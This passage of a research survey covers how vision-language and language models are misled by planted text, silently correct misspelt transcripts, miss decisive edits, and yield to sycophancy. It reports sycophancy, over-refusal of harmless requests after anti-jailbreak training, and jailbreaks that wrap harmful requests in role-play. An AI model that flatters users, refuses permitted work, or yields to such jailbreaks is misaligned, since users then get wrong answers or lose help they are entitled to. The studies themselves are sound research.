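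Lu and colleagues tested four VLMs on 8,558 attacked pictures. The defence corrected 67.9–75.0% of the errors caused by the attack, and it made 0.5–1.1% of the correct answers to attacked pictures wrong. A prompt that asked the VLM to look for suspicious text before answering corrected only 18.8–29.2% of the errors and made 2.3–13.0% of the correct answers wrong.

GPT-4.1-mini, the only commercial model in the study, improved from 72.7% to 85.8%. It already correctly answered about 99% of the questions about objects beside sticky notes, so nearly all of its gain came from a harder set in which a VLM had generated the misleading text.

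The harm rate covers only attacked pictures, where the added text is meant to mislead. The researchers also used 1,000 ordinary questions that require reading, where the text is the evidence. On these, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its original score with QuISE. The comparison of answers fails when the VLM gives the same wrong answer twice. Suppose the user asks where a bus is going and QuISE replaces the destination on its front. The VLM may take its answer from an advertisement on the side in both edited pictures, and QuISE will return that wrong answer.

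Comparing answers still prevents much of the damage. With one edited picture and no comparison, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 40% of its reading score. With three edited pictures and a requirement that all the answers match, it kept 83%, and the recovery rate fell slightly, from 73.9% to 72.4%. QuISE caused no errors on about 9,000 questions that didn't need text. It suits an application that mostly identifies objects, but losing a fifth of the reading score would be a serious problem for one that reads invoices.

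### Image encoders that receive the question

Another approach is to give the question to the image encoder. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (Mao, Lin and Chu, 2026) does this with an encoder called LIVE. A text encoder turns the question into numbers, and LIVE processes these together with the image patches, so one picture can have many encodings, depending on the question. A Gemini model wrote questions and answers about ImageNet photos, producing about 16.4 million training examples. Training moves LIVE's encoding of the picture and question towards the text encoder's encoding of the correct answer.

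Given a picture of an apple labelled "iPod", LIVE attends to the label when asked about the text and to the apple when asked about the fruit. Its measured results are less impressive. The researchers wrote the name of a wrong class on ImageNet photos and compared LIVE with the ordinary encoder it was built from, which received no instruction. When told to ignore the text, LIVE named the object correctly 51.5% of the time, against 48.3% for the ordinary encoder. In a similar test of naming the written word, LIVE scored 39.0% and the ordinary encoder 10.5%.

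Changing the instruction therefore changes LIVE's output, but it helps LIVE read text far more than ignore it. This may be because text encoders often handle negation poorly, which Mao and colleagues list among LIVE's limitations, so an instruction such as "Ignoring text, what is the object?" may draw attention to the text.

*Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) adds small layers to an existing image encoder so that the image patches can use the words of a prompt. In one test, the encoder had to find pictures containing the same small object, such as a fruit bowl, among many pictures of similar kitchens. The modified encoder was 96.0% accurate, compared with 43.7% for the original. Its accuracy fell by 48 points when the prompt named the wrong object. The test shows that a prompt can redirect an encoder from a whole scene to a small object, but it did not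 include misleading text.

### When the question does not settle whether text is relevant

False text still often misleads recent commercial models. *VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added captions to videos and asked 5,063 multiple-choice questions about what the videos showed. Each video had a version with no added caption, one with an accurate caption and one with a caption that was wrong about one visible fact.

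| Model | No caption | Accurate caption | False caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.9% | 96.8% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.5% | 98.0% | 68.1% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 93.4% | 99.2% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 93.1% | 99.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 89.1% | 98.7% | 47.1% |

When a false caption turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the model nearly always chose the option the caption supported. The largest Qwen3.5 model did only slightly better than the smallest, though it has more than 40 times as many parameters.

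Zhu and colleagues count trusting the caption as an error, so they had to reword questions that the caption might properly answer. For example, "What is the price?" could refer to a price in the caption or to one on a shelf in the video, so they asked for the price on the shelf tag instead. Ordinary users will often ask the ambiguous version, and then the model can't tell from the question which text to use.

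Whether a label is relevant can depend on what else the picture shows. If somebody asks "What is this?" about an apple labelled "iPod", the label is irrelevant, but on a closed box the same label is probably the best evidence available. A rule that ignores text whenever the question is about an object would get the box wrong.

Other questions require a model to judge how text looks while ignoring what it means. Zhou and colleagues asked models to identify the font of text that spelled the name of a different font. The Qwen models scored 6.7%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 15 fonts.

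Text can also be useful evidence without deciding the answer. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to estimate where photos were taken. A street sign is a legitimate clue, but it can mislead. The Dutch-sounding signs in Holland, Michigan, for example, might suggest the Netherlands even though the surroundings look North American. The researchers made versions of each photo in which they erased some of the text or replaced it with text that fitted the location, was unrelated to it or pointed to a different place.

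The median error rose from 282 km with the original text to 1,347 km with text that pointed to a false location. Depending on the model, 6.5–20.1% of guesses fell within 50 km of that location. Unrelated text that wasn't meant to suggest any place also increased the average error by 959 km compared with erased text. The models had to give coordinates without reasoning first, so these figures may overstate the problem for models that reason before answering.

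Ignoring all text would be a poor solution to this task. On a score that gives 100 for the exact location and halves with about every 139 km of error, the models averaged 47.1 with the original text, 37.7 with the text erased and 29.9 with text that pointed to a different place. Assuming that erasing text has the same effect as ignoring it, ignoring text would raise the average score only if more than about 55% of photos had misleading text.

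For the video captions, the same calculation gives a much lower threshold. The 11 models in that study averaged 98.5% with accurate captions, 90.1% with none and 51.9% with false ones. Ignoring captions would improve average accuracy once more than about 18% of them were false. Whether a model should trust text depends partly on how often text of that kind is wrong, and the model may not be able to tell that from the question or the picture.

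Zhu and colleagues' remedy, DEAR, tries to weigh the evidence case by case. One component checks whether the caption and the video conflict. If they do, a second component picks the more credible evidence and hides the rest. The model then answers from the edited video, with no mention of the conflict. On 500 videos with false captions, this raised the accuracy of three commercial models from 47.2–64.0% to 81.8–85.2%, and it did not reduce their accuracy on videos without captions. But hiding every caption would probably give about 90% accuracy on the same test, because the researchers had removed the questions that a caption could properly answer.

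## Corrected documents and overlooked changes of wording

A model's knowledge of language can make it misreport a text, just as a false caption can make it misreport a video. If a scanned page contains the misspelt word "prbolem", a VLM asked to transcribe the page may write "problem". Anyone who sees only the transcript can't tell that the page contained a mistake.

### How expectations help and mislead a reader

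Bayes' rule describes how a reader should combine the marks on a page with knowledge of the language:

P(word | image) ∝ P(image | word) × P(word)

The first factor on the right is how well the marks fit a word, and the second is how likely that word is in its sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "problem" is 10,000 times as likely as "prbolem" before anyone looks at the page. On a blurred scan, the marks might fit "prbolem" only 10 times as well as "problem". The odds are then 1,000 to 1 for "problem", so a good reader writes that and is nearly always right. On a sharp scan, the marks might fit "prbolem" a million times as well, which makes the odds 100 to 1 for the misspelling. A reader who relies too heavily on the language will still write "problem". VLMs learn which words are likely from their training on text, though they don't calculate these odds explicitly.

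These expectations can be useful. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) cites work on old German city directories, where a model given both the page image and a flawed transcript brought the character error rate below 1%. The same approach helped with handwritten Urdu, but only under some conditions. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (2025) tests models on correcting misspelt text in real images, a task in which the corrected text is the right answer.

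Whether a misspelling is an irrelevant change therefore depends on the task. Someone searching a folder of scans for "problem" wants to find the page even if the word is misspelled there. A lawyer or historian may need a literal copy, in which case every altered letter matters and silently correcting one is an error.

### Transcribing altered pages

Lee, Mohta and colleagues at Amazon measured this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026). They took 1,706 documents, 891 from arXiv and 815 from GitHub, and altered some of the longer words in three ways:

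- random letters replaced the whole word ("standard" became "xkpmewqi");
- the inner letters changed places ("sdanartd");
- similar-looking letters replaced some of the originals ("stsnbard").

The researchers then turned the altered text into page images, so they knew what a faithful transcript should contain. They tested two general VLMs, four VLMs specialised for optical character recognition (OCR), and Tesseract, a traditional OCR program that works character by character. The table shows the loss in F1 points on the arXiv documents. F1 is a word-level score that penalises missing and wrongly added words. A minus sign means the score rose.

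| System | Random letters | Scrambled letters | Similar-looking letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, general | 9.9 | 11.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, general | 1.9 | 6.5 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2, specialised | 4.7 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| MinerU 2.5, specialised | 2.2 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, specialised | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| GLM-OCR, specialised | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Tesseract, traditional | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

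On unaltered arXiv pages, Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest score, 92.6%, compared with 89.0% for Tesseract. A test on clean pages alone would therefore have favoured Qwen3-VL-235B, even though it lost 12.4 points when the pages were altered and Tesseract lost only 0.2.

Qwen3-VL-235B copied random letters fairly well but did worse when a real word was still recognisable, so unfamiliar strings alone don't explain its errors. When a letter is replaced by one that looks similar, an ordinary misreading can produce the same result as a correction, because mistaking the new letter for the old one restores the original word. Scrambled words give better evidence of correction, because confusing two similar letters can't turn "sdanartd" into "standard".

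The paper also reports how often each system gave the original word when it got an altered word wrong. For similar-looking letters on arXiv pages, the figure was 80% for Qwen3-VL-235B, 66% for GLM-OCR and 15% for Tesseract. Lee and colleagues write at one point that GLM-OCR predicts the original word 66% of the time, but that figure covers only its errors, and its loss of only 1.6 points suggests that it got few altered words wrong.

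The prompt had instructions to return the page in Markdown, a plain-text format, and to add no text that wasn't in the document. It didn't cover misspellings, so a model could have treated correcting them as part of doing the job well.

The team's larger study (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean, with about 5% of the characters on each page altered. On English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by up to 6.9 points for general VLMs, 3.4 for specialised ones and 0.7 for traditional OCR. The researchers attribute this order to how strongly each system favours likely text. But a strong language model doesn't have to correct what it transcribes. The error rate of Gemini 3 Flash, a general VLM, rose by at most 0.23 points, and none of its errors on scrambled words restored the original. GPT-5.4-mini's rose by about 2 points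 on scrambled words and on similar-looking letters.

This study also reports error rates for the altered words, which let us estimate how often a model changes them back to the originals. GPT-5.4-mini got 3.4% of scrambled words wrong, and 24% of those errors were the original word, so it corrected about 0.8% of all scrambled words. For olmOCR-2, a specialised model, the equivalent figure is about 2.8%. These rates may be too low. Qwen3-VL-4B seemed to get only 4% of scrambled words wrong on whole pages, but when the researchers highlighted one scrambled word and asked it to read only that word, it copied 69% exactly and restored the original in 4.9% of cases.

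Scrambling 7% of the words on a page also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unaltered words, from 0.4% to 2.9%. Because these words make up most of the page, they accounted for most of the new errors.

Models can also correct real documents inconsistently. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that the model Qwen 3.6, when transcribing historical Uruguayan documents, corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but kept the misspelt "permamentes". A historian can't assume that such a transcript follows either the writer's spelling or the modern standard. The traditional program docTR didn't appear to correct spelling, but it made recognition errors.

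Lee and colleagues recommend traditional OCR or carefully chosen specialised VLMs for literal transcripts. This advice works better for English than for other languages. On unaltered Korean pages, Tesseract got about 40% of the words wrong, while Gemini 3 Flash got 5% wrong.

### Questions that no longer match their answers

A model can also overlook a change of wording when it answers a question about a text. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT, an early language model, on questions about short passages. BERT had been trained to recognise questions that the passage didn't answer. In one passage, the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline "San Mateo". Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed, BERT gave "San Mateo" a probability of 98%. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, the probability rose to 99%.

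They found such questions with a search:

1. Replace a name in the question with up to 256 randomly chosen names of the same type.
2. Keep the five versions that most increase the probability of the old answer.
3. Stop if the model now gives the old answer a higher probability than it did for the original question. Otherwise, replace another name, up to six times in all.

The search succeeded for 54.7% of the questions BERT had tried to answer, and 34.5% for RoBERTa, a later model. These are worst-case rates, because the search could try thousands of versions of each question. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand and found that 84% of those with replaced names were proper questions that now needed a different answer or had none. Replacing other words, such as verbs, succeeded more often, but only 51% of the successful ones were valid.

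Training BERT on randomly altered questions labelled as having no answer cut the attack's success rate from 54.7% to 18.9%. Overall F1 stayed at 76.5%, but F1 fell from 77.1% to 72.2% on answerable questions and rose on unanswerable ones. Some of the improvement therefore came from BERT answering "no answer" more often.

Another experiment suggests that the model also learned to use more of the question. Welbl and colleagues trained models on passages that contained, for example, only one date, so a model could answer any "when" question by finding the date. They then tested the models on passages with several dates or numbers. Adding altered questions to the training raised the share of exact answers from 48.9% to 58.4% for dates and from 38.7% to 48.7% for numbers. The passages contained the answers, so replying "no answer" more often wouldn't have helped.

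### Paired tests for text

Other researchers developed paired examples for language models at about the same time. Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList (2020) includes invariance tests, which make an irrelevant change, and directional tests, which make a change that should shift the output in a particular direction. Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets, which experts create by making small edits to existing test examples, usually to change the correct answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) trained models on similarly edited examples, which they called counterfactually augmented data. The pairs below are invented.

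| Method | First version | Second version | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance test | "The flight to Oslo was late again." | "The flight to Lima was late again." | The sentiment score stays the same |
| Directional test | "The flight to Oslo was late again." | "The flight to Oslo was late again, and the crew were rude." | The sentiment score falls |
| Contrast set, for a passage about a museum that opened in 1921 and moved in 1958 | "When did the museum open?" | "When did the museum move?" | The answer changes from 1921 to 1958 |
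| Counterfactually augmented data | "The film is slow, and I loved it." (positive) | "The film is slow, and I hated it." (negative) | The model trains on both, each with its own label |

An invariance test detects false alarms. A directional test can detect misses, but only if it requires the score to change. If it only requires that the score not rise, a model that always gives the same score will pass. A contrast set is stricter because the model has to change its answer to the correct new one.

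Counterfactually augmented data changes the label along with the example, unlike ordinary augmentation. The two film reviews share nearly all their words, so the model can't get both right by relying on "film" or "slow". People have to write these edits, which is expensive. Welbl and colleagues describe their altered questions as counterfactual examples that need no extra annotation, though some are malformed or keep the old answer.

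### One decisive change to a familiar problem

Newer tests alter problems that were probably in models' training data. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which can be explained by simply counting the days.

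Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each version ten times with their reasoning modes off. They got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 adults got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. Every model did worse on the altered riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop.

The models leaned towards trick answers and people towards literal ones, and the models were also worse at telling when a riddle had a trick. The models gave a trick answer to 82.7% of original riddles and 49.7% of altered ones, while people did so for 63.3% and 11.6%. If we treat these as hits and false alarms, d′, which measures how well they told the two kinds of riddle apart, is about 0.9 for the models and 1.5 for people. This comparison is rough because the figures combine nine quite different models.

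In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and tested 11 models. The commercial models were released between October 2024 and May 2025. The best models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles but did much worse on the altered ones, often repeating the solution to the original. Among five open models, Qwen2.5 7B gave the most correct answers, 74, and Mistral 7B the fewest, 33.

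Similar results exist for mathematics. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered 97 puzzles, many requiring mathematics, so that their answers became obvious. All the models tested did much better on the harder originals, and some of their wrong solutions to the easy versions followed the original solution almost exactly. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, also reports performance drops that memorisation had hidden. Both studies are from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about how often current models make these mistakes.

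*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a medical version of the test and matters more in practice. It contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the symptoms or history that distinguish two similar diseases, so the correct diagnosis changes. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% valid. The last column below counts only pairs in which the model diagnosed the first case correctly.

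| Model | First case correct | Both cases correct | Repeated the old diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |

When GPT-5 diagnosed the first case correctly, it got the second right only 29% of the time. It repeated the old diagnosis in 52% of cases and gave a different wrong one in the other 19%. Counting only repeated diagnoses would therefore understate how often it failed.

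Chen and colleagues' results only weakly support their argument that better models have stronger expectations and so overlook contrary evidence more often. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had high rates of repetition, but so did some much less accurate models, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between a model's size and its robustness. They chose cases in which the correct diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally probable, so repetition rates would probably be lower for ordinary patients.

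### Questions with "not" in them

Adding "not" is one of the smallest edits that can change an answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) pairs questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second. The paper's 105,048 examples come from six existing benchmarks on facts, logic and images, and use four forms of negation, including "never" and "by no means".

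When GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the original question correctly, it gave a different answer to the negated one in 48.0% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 60.3%. Of the six open models, Gemma 3 27B did best with 62.6% and Llama 3.1 8B worst with 28.9%. When models changed their answers, the new answer was usually still in the right category, such as cities.

Models repeated an answer more often the more confident they had been in it. We might expect the opposite, since knowing the capital should help a model rule Madrid out. Experiments on the inner workings of open models suggest that "not" does affect how the model retrieves the answer, but sometimes too weakly to change it. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer and strengthens a few default alternatives, such as Paris. One head's attention to the words that lead to the answer, such as "Spain",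 fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated itself.

To test whether the weak effect of "not" caused the failures, the researchers doubled the changes it had produced in selected neurons. The model still repeated the original answer in 58.6% of the failed cases but not in the rest, which is good evidence that the strength of the effect matters.

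They also used the finding to train Gemma 3 12B. The training target extends the shift that the negation already causes:

target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores), with β ≥ 1

For each question, β is the smallest value at which another answer beats the old one by a set margin, which is larger if the model was more confident in the old answer. Training on one benchmark raised the rate of changed answers on the other five from 46.9% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original questions stayed about the same.

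Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate about as much, to 86.5%, but taught the model to rely on a few stock answers. When the most common stock answer was also the one it had to avoid, the model changed its answer in only 18.8% of cases, down from 34.2% before training. A test that counted only changed answers would have missed this shortcut. Another test could use questions such as "Isn't Madrid the capital of Spain?", where the negation doesn't change what the user wants to know.

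*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether a negation appeared as a prefix, as in "unlikely", or as the word "not", even though the meaning was the same. Models can therefore respond to an irrelevant difference in wording, and they can also overlook a negation that changes the answer. The paper cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prohibition used a simple negation.

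### Four explanations for a missed change

When a model keeps its old answer after a decisive edit, the answer alone doesn't reveal why. Four explanations would call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model did not perceive the detail | It succeeds when the same text is larger or typed |
| Memory of a familiar version outweighed the detail | It succeeds when the problem has the same logic but a new setting |
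| The model took the detail for a typing error | It succeeds when the prompt states that the wording is deliberate |
| The model noticed the detail but did not mention it | Its reasoning mentions the detail, but its final answer does not |

Poor perception can explain errors on a scan whose letters are too small to read, but not the failures on typed riddles, medical cases and negated questions. For altered pages, Lee and colleagues examined how Qwen3-VL-4B processes the text internally. On average, the model gave more attention to a scrambled word than to the original, and its final layer represented the two differently. They conclude that the model detects the alteration and corrects it anyway.

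Their own data leave room for doubt, because those averages also include the many words the model copied correctly. Of the 20 scrambled words it corrected, 19 were in the quarter whose representations had changed least, where attention to the word was also slightly lower. The model may therefore have barely registered the alteration in these words.

The evidence that memory causes these failures is strongest for the riddles. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A general weakness in reasoning would have lowered both scores. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* used another control, having o1 and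 Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite each easy puzzle with a different setting but the same logic. If a model solves the rewritten puzzle but fails the familiar-looking one, the logic can't be the cause of the failure.

These experiments don't rule out the typing-error explanation. A person who knows the cowboy riddle and hears that he left on Monday may assume the speaker has misremembered it and answer the usual version. A model might do the same, and might treat the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a slip. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence stating that the wording is exact and comparing its effect with that of a general reminder to read carefully.

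Lee and colleagues tried something similar on altered pages, warning two models that the page might contain typos and scrambled words and telling them to copy everything exactly without correcting it. The extra errors caused by the alterations fell by roughly 30–50%, but this overstates the gain because both models made more errors on unaltered pages with the new prompt. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the total error rate on scrambled pages fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3% to 1.7%. Some of the errors therefore depended on how the model interpreted the task. Because the prompt combined a warning with an instruction, we can't tell which one helped.

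It is hardest to show that a model noticed a detail when the model never mentions it. Chen and colleagues examined GPT-5's reasoning on the medical cases it got wrong. In over 35% of them, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive evidence. In 43%, it mentioned the evidence but analysed it too little, and in 22% it explained the evidence away. (The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the cases where GPT-5 mentioned the evidence, but all three add up to about 100%, so they are probably shares of all the errors.) In the last two groups, the evidence had reached the model's reasoning. The first group is ambiguous, because a model may use or reject evidence without writing about it. Asking the model afterwards whether anything looked unusual doesn't resolve this, because the question gives it a reason to look again.

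More reasoning helps in some cases, but the evidence is thin. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that structured prompts reliably improved results on altered puzzles but didn't close the gap. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, still repeated 46.1% of the old diagnoses. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B follow a fixed procedure of looking for evidence that separates the candidate diseases and checking what each disease should have caused. This lowered its rate of repeated diagnoses from 43.5% to 38.3%, and to 33.8% when it could also use solved training cases. Accuracy on the first cases rose from 40.3% to 69.5%, so the procedure didn't reduce misses just by making the model more likely to change its answer.

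Lee and colleagues also turned on their two models' reasoning modes, but neither model produced any reasoning about the page, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would prevent silent corrections. The riddle study doesn't test the effect of extended reasoning either, because all its models answered without it, though they included some of the newest in any of these puzzle tests.

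## Training language models to answer consistently

A model that repeats a memorised answer to an altered riddle misses a change that matters. Models also make the opposite error, giving up a correct answer because the user prefers a wrong one. Researchers call this sycophancy. If somebody asks what 2 + 2 is and adds that they like the answer 5, the correct answer is still 4, so a model that switches to 5 has responded to a change it should have ignored.

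*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, treats sycophancy as a failure of the rule f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the model and g adds the user's opinion to the question x. Consistency training tries to enforce this rule by training a model to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue. The training target is the model's own response to the plain prompt, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

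### Matching outputs or internal values

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions at Google DeepMind. The output-level version, BCT, comes from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). It has three steps:

1. Take a plain prompt, p, and add a cue to make a second prompt, p′.
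2. Have the model answer p, and save the answer, y.
3. Train the model to give y in response to p′.

The third step minimises cross-entropy on the saved answer:

−log P(y | p′)

The activation-level version, ACT, compares values inside the network instead. Let h(p′) be the trained model's internal values at one layer and one position in the text, and h₀(p) the original model's values for the plain prompt. The loss is

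average over layers and positions of ‖h(p′) − h₀(p)‖²

The training applies only to the text that both prompts end with, because training on every position was unstable. If the cue comes before the question, the model learns to process the question as though the cue weren't there.

### Effects on sycophancy and useful behaviour

The researchers trained the model on questions where the user favoured a wrong answer, then tested it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the table, "Resisted" is the share of questions on which the model didn't choose the user's wrong suggestion, and "Accuracy" is its score without any suggestion.

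| Model | BCT, resisted | BCT, accuracy | ACT, resisted | ACT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% | 48.9% → 64.0% | 61.0% → 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% | 70.4% → 82.4% | 76.9% → 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% | 62.1% → 73.3% | 65.9% → 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% | 67.8% → 80.1% | 81.4% → 83.3% |
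| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% | 86.0% → 86.7% | 90.3% → 87.8% |

The Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points, mostly without losing accuracy. Gemini had less room to improve, and ACT reduced its accuracy by more than it increased its resistance. Using the model's own answers as targets mattered. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell to 66.4%.

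The side effects were larger when Irpan and colleagues used the same methods against jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in role-play or other distracting text. BCT cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that resemble attacks. Its answer rate fell from 98.1% to 73.1% on one set of these requests and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another. ACT preserved more of these answers, but 52.2% of the attacks still succeeded. The two harmless sets are small, with 105 and 86 requests. Every request in them was chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests like these to the training would help.

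They also warn that a model trained this way might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test can't detect that, because the user's suggestion is always wrong.

### Two remarks that differ by a few words

Suppose an adult asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" The usual answer is yes, at the dose on the packet. Now add one of two invented remarks:

- "I've distrusted ibuprofen for years, and a clever assistant like you will surely agree that the answer is no."
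- "I've taken warfarin for years, and a clever assistant like you will surely agree that the answer is no."

Both prompts contain the same flattery. The first adds only an opinion, so the answer should stay the same. The second mentions a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding, so the answer should become no, or at least "not without asking your doctor". To train the model to resist flattery, a developer has to decide what to delete to make the plain prompt.

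| Remark | Correct answer | Target if the whole remark goes | Target if only the flattery goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts ibuprofen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takes warfarin | No | Yes | No |

Deleting the whole remark trains the model to ignore the warfarin. The training loss would not reveal the mistake, because it falls as the model learns to ignore the drug. A test containing only wrong opinions would not reveal it either. The mistake would show up as misses in a test that included remarks like the second one, or in use, when people on different medicines received the same advice.

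Developers make this choice when they write the cues and the plain prompts, and they also rely on the model answering the plain prompts well. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. They first fine-tuned models to become sycophantic, then applied consistency training. On average, ACT raised the sycophancy rate by 18.8 points and BCT by 10.0, though the BCT result varied too much between runs to be statistically significant. Across their methods, the average effect was about +20 points for Llama base models but close to zero for the instruction-tuned versions. These results don't contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually answered well when the prompt contained no cue.

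### Correct hints and real evidence

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether consistency training teaches models which cues to follow, which earlier tests had left out. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two related methods. One matches attention patterns, and the other uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it. The cues were bare hints, such as "I believe the answer is B".

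All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong hints. But on questions the models got wrong without a hint, hints naming the right answer lost about as much influence as hints naming another wrong answer, with a difference of at most 7 points. Every training hint came before the question, and when the hint came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence.

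It is debatable whether ignoring a correct hint is a fault. The hints gave no reasons, so to follow only the right ones, a model would have to recognise a correct answer it hadn't found itself. About 80% of the hints in training were wrong, so it was sensible for the model to learn to distrust them all. The researchers also tried BCT targets that took account of whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the whole effect. They point to another study in which hints were right half the time and models were rewarded for correct answers instead of unchanged ones. Those models kept their performance when the hint was right.

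Evidence is a better test of whether a model ignores too much. A reference note can change which composer a reasonable reader would name for a concerto, even though it doesn't change who wrote it. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandoned a correct answer under mere pressure and how often they corrected a wrong one when given such a note. They trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers rather than using consistency training. On a fact-checking dataset, teaching Llama 3.1 8B to withstand pressure reduced unsupported changes by 32.9 points but also reduced justified corrections by about 50 points. Training on examples of both pressure and evidence reduced unsupported changes by 26.4 points and slightly increased justified corrections. This benefit resembles that of mixed training on misleading text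 in pictures, but it was less reliable. Joint training failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

The same pattern appears in commercial models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, attributed the same claim either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so a test of sycophancy alone would strongly favour Opus. But Opus adopted the trustworthy source's claim only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. Counting adoption of the source's claim as a hit and of the user's as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.2 for Opus and 1.3 for Sonnet, so by this measure Opus hardly distinguished a textbook from an unsupported opinion. However, on half of the questions the claim was wrong and the model had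 answered correctly by itself, so it sometimes had good reason to reject the textbook too.

Prompts against sycophancy had a similar effect within each model. Although they mentioned only the user, they also made models less likely to accept claims from trustworthy sources. Models followed the user's false claim about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer, so trying to please the user can't be the whole explanation. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is partly ordinary belief updating that gives unsupported claims too much weight.

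### Fairness tests and relevant differences

Many fairness tests change the social group mentioned in a prompt and count any change in the answer as bias. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 of them give models better scores for treating groups identically. A model that ignored race, sex and religion could get a perfect score on these 32, just as a model that gives the same answer to every input never reacts to an irrelevant change.

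Their own suite has eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four concern facts, such as US law or which religious groups face persecution in a country, and four depend on stated values. In each benchmark, half the questions require distinguishing between groups and half require treating them equally. For example, one question asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Its counterpart asks about a tiara, which both should feel free to wear.

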